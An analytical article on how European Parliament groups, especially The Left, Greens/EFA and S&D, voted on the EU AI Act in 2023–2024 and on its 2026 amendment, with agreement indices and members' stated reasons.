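Volpicelli (2023) gives the best available description of the June vote by group. He wrote that S&D, the EPP, Renew and the Greens backed the text, and did not include The Left in that coalition. A list of supporting groups is much weaker evidence than a roll call, because it doesn't show whether some Greens or Socialists dissented, or whether members of The Left mostly voted against the mandate or abstained.

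The comparison is firmer for committee members, because their names appear in the roll calls of both May 2023 and March 2024. All 23 S&D members who had backed the draft also voted for the final law. Nine of the eleven Greens did the same, and the other two voted against it. Of The Left's six, only Björk voted for the law.

S&D's single abstention in March came from Maria Grapini of Romania, whose reasons are unconfirmed.

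### How united was each group?

For March 2024, the agreement index works out as follows:

- The Left: 21 voted against and 8 did something else, so (21 − 4) / 29 = 17 / 29, or about 0.59.
- Greens/EFA: 58 voted for and 6 did something else, so (58 − 3) / 64 = 55 / 64, or about 0.86.
- S&D: 129 voted for and 1 abstained, so (129 − 0.5) / 130 = 128.5 / 130, or about 0.99.

The index excludes non-voters. According to European Parliament data, 8 of The Left's 37 members did not vote, compared with 8 of 72 in Greens/EFA and 10 of 140 in S&D. The Left had by far the highest share of non-voters, at over a fifth.

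The missing votes could not have changed the order of the three groups. If every non-voter in The Left and the Greens had opposed the law, the Greens would still have scored slightly higher, at 0.71 to The Left's 0.68. S&D's lowest possible score was 0.882, just above the Greens' highest possible score of 0.875.

There is also less reason to suspect that Greens or Socialists avoided the AI Act vote. The same 64 Greens and 130 S&D members voted on both the Act and the media freedom law immediately before it, whereas three members of The Left voted on the media law but not on the Act.

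The vote on the media law, another compromise that day, also allows a rough comparison of each group's unity. The Greens scored 0.98 on it, so they were more divided on the AI Act. S&D scored 0.94, with five abstentions, so it was slightly more united on the AI Act. The Left was the least united of the three on both laws.

### The Greens who voted against

Four of the six Green opponents were Pirates: Patrick Breyer of Germany, and Markéta Gregorová, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa of Czechia. Pirate parties campaign mainly on privacy and digital rights, and these four were their only MEPs. The other two opponents, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême, were French. As in The Left, the split mostly followed party lines. All six had supported the media law, so they did not oppose every compromise.

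On the day of the vote, European Pirates (2024) blamed the closed trilogue negotiations for completely changing Parliament's position on biometric mass surveillance. They said the law would now let the police use error-prone facial recognition in public spaces.

The Pirates had announced their opposition a month earlier, when the two committees approved the agreement. But they still claimed some successes in European Pirates' *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* (2024), including the ban on social scoring and the high-risk classification of e-proctoring, software that monitors students during exams.

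Patrick Breyer was harsher, calling the Act an "instruction manual" for governments that wanted to introduce biometric mass surveillance. He thought the exceptions could make live facial recognition permanent, because more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants and the police would always have somebody to look for.

This is a serious problem with a rule that depends on the purpose of a search. But the law also requires limits on the time, place and people covered by each use, so permanent surveillance would need one authorisation after another. Whether the limits work depends on how strictly courts and authorities apply them.

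Breyer also complained that governments could still classify people by race. He was partly right. The Act bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, but it exempts some police sorting of such data.

Much of what the Pirates said matches Ernst's comments on live facial recognition, recordings and lie detectors. But the Pirates concentrated on state surveillance, while The Left also attacked the influence of Big Tech and the treatment of migrants.

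The Pirates had also viewed Parliament's own text more favourably than The Left did. Breyer and Kolaja voted for the draft in committee, while none of The Left's members did. After the plenary vote in June, Patrick Breyer (2023) called Parliament's support for a ban on live facial recognition a historic success for the civil rights movement, although Parliament had just rejected a ban on automated behavioural surveillance by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions. Konečná, by contrast, had said the day before the vote that she couldn't support the mandate without amendments.

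For Breyer and Kolaja, then, the trilogue turned an acceptable text into an unacceptable one.

Biteau's and Carême's reasons for their votes are unconfirmed. Earlier that day, Carême was the only member of Greens/EFA to support a request for votes on amendments to the media law, which much of The Left (20 members) also supported. In June 2024 he won re-election on La France Insoumise's list and moved to The Left. He was probably close to the group by March, but that doesn't establish why he opposed the AI Act.

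### Why the other Greens and S&D supported the law

Most Greens and Socialists had wanted stronger limits on surveillance than they got. Agence Europe reported that in June 2023 the EPP disagreed with S&D, Greens/EFA, Renew and The Left over biometric identification. *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), by the digital rights network EDRi, says that MEPs from all seven political groups had agreed to the draft deal containing the bans. The Left's negotiators could accept the bans even though the group's committee members did not support the text as a whole.

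The three groups were still cooperating near the end of the trilogue. According to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, negotiators from S&D, Greens/EFA, Renew and The Left met in Parliament to discuss how far the bans should go. Ten MEPs, including Benifei, hosted the event, and 20 campaign organisations took part.

S&D had a particular stake in the law because its member Benifei was one of the law's two rapporteurs. Just before the June vote, he told MEPs that the text would help both to preserve democracy and to support innovation, according to the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023), the record of that part of the sitting. He also promised to fight for Parliament's position in talks with the Council, according to BIA's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*, a copy of Parliament's press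 release.

In March 2024, Benifei told Table.Media that, thanks to Parliament, Europe would ban unacceptable AI practices and protect the rights of workers and citizens. That was a reasonable claim about the law as a whole, but the Council had got most of what it wanted on live facial recognition.

The Greens had made more specific claims in June. In Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), Kim van Sparrentak welcomed binding rules for models such as ChatGPT and credited the group with provisions on AI's environmental impact. Sergey Lagodinsky listed the assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, along with bans on biometric mass surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing. He called the bans "a big win for our group" and thought the text balanced regulation and innovation reasonably well.

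The final law weakened almost everything on that list. It also reduced the environmental provisions, although developers of general-purpose models generally have to document their energy use. Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak, who had negotiated for the group, still voted for the law.

The choice of baseline explains much of this. In June, Lagodinsky had stressed that the Commission's proposal did not contain the bans the Greens had won. The final law was still an improvement on that proposal, since it added bans on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and on scraping facial images. The Pirates instead compared the law with Parliament's June position, against which it was a defeat.

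Benifei's role probably made it harder for S&D to reject the agreement. But The Left had negotiators too, so taking part in the negotiations can't be the whole explanation.

### How the objections on the right differed

The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against the Act, more than any other group. Eight came from the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), seven from members outside any group, six from Greens/EFA and two from Renew. The EPP and the far-right Identity and Democracy group cast one each.

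The seven members outside any group included two Greek Communists, three Catalan separatists and a German satirist. Only about 11 of the 46 opponents belonged to right-wing parties.

The Left was the only group in which most voting members opposed the law. ECR supported it by 38 votes to 8, with 13 abstentions, and Identity and Democracy by 41 to 1, with 11 abstentions. ECR was less united than The Left, with an agreement index of 0.47.

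The Left mostly wanted stricter rules for companies and the police. Right-wing and liberal critics were more likely to say the rules would burden business. Renew's Svenja Hahn, for example, worried about bureaucracy and abstained.

The Left and the far right overlapped on surveillance. In The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*, Markus Buchheit of the far-right Alternative for Germany compared support for live facial recognition to the authoritarianism of the Chinese Communist Party. On this issue he was closer to The Left than to the EPP, which wanted to give the police more freedom. He abstained in March 2024.

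The eight ECR members' reasons for voting against the Act are unconfirmed and may have differed. Eugen Jurzyca had also opposed the draft in committee, while Rob Rooken had supported it.

Two Swedish members of the EPP, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, moved in the opposite direction to Breyer and Kolaja. They opposed the committee draft but voted for the final law. The trilogue had given the police and companies more freedom, which might explain the change, although the two members may have had other reasons.

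### The vote to amend the Act in June 2026

On 16 June 2026, Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. It postponed some of the Act's duties and banned "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of people without their consent.

The figures below come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* and cover the final plenary vote on the provisional agreement with the Council, labelled amendment 118. A motion by Patriots for Europe to reject the agreement failed in a separate vote.

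| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 | 7 |

The Left again cast more votes against than any other group, this time more than half of all votes against. Most Greens and S&D members again voted in favour, though less uniformly than in 2024. The agreement index was 0.63 for The Left, 0.64 for Greens/EFA and 0.83 for S&D, so The Left and the Greens were almost equally united, but on opposite sides. Europeans had elected a new Parliament in June 2024, so changes since the earlier vote partly reflect different members.

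The Greens and The Left criticised the amending law for similar reasons. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that both groups accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail" and saw no need to reopen the Act. Both also welcomed the ban on nudification tools. Most Greens still voted for the package, but most of The Left did not.

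On the right, by contrast, the main complaint was that the changes did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Piotr Müller said ECR would abstain for this reason, and 62 of the group's 75 voting members did so.

The Left now objected to reopening the Act, although most of its members had voted against it in 2024. Those who thought the Act too weak had good reason to oppose delaying the duties it did contain.
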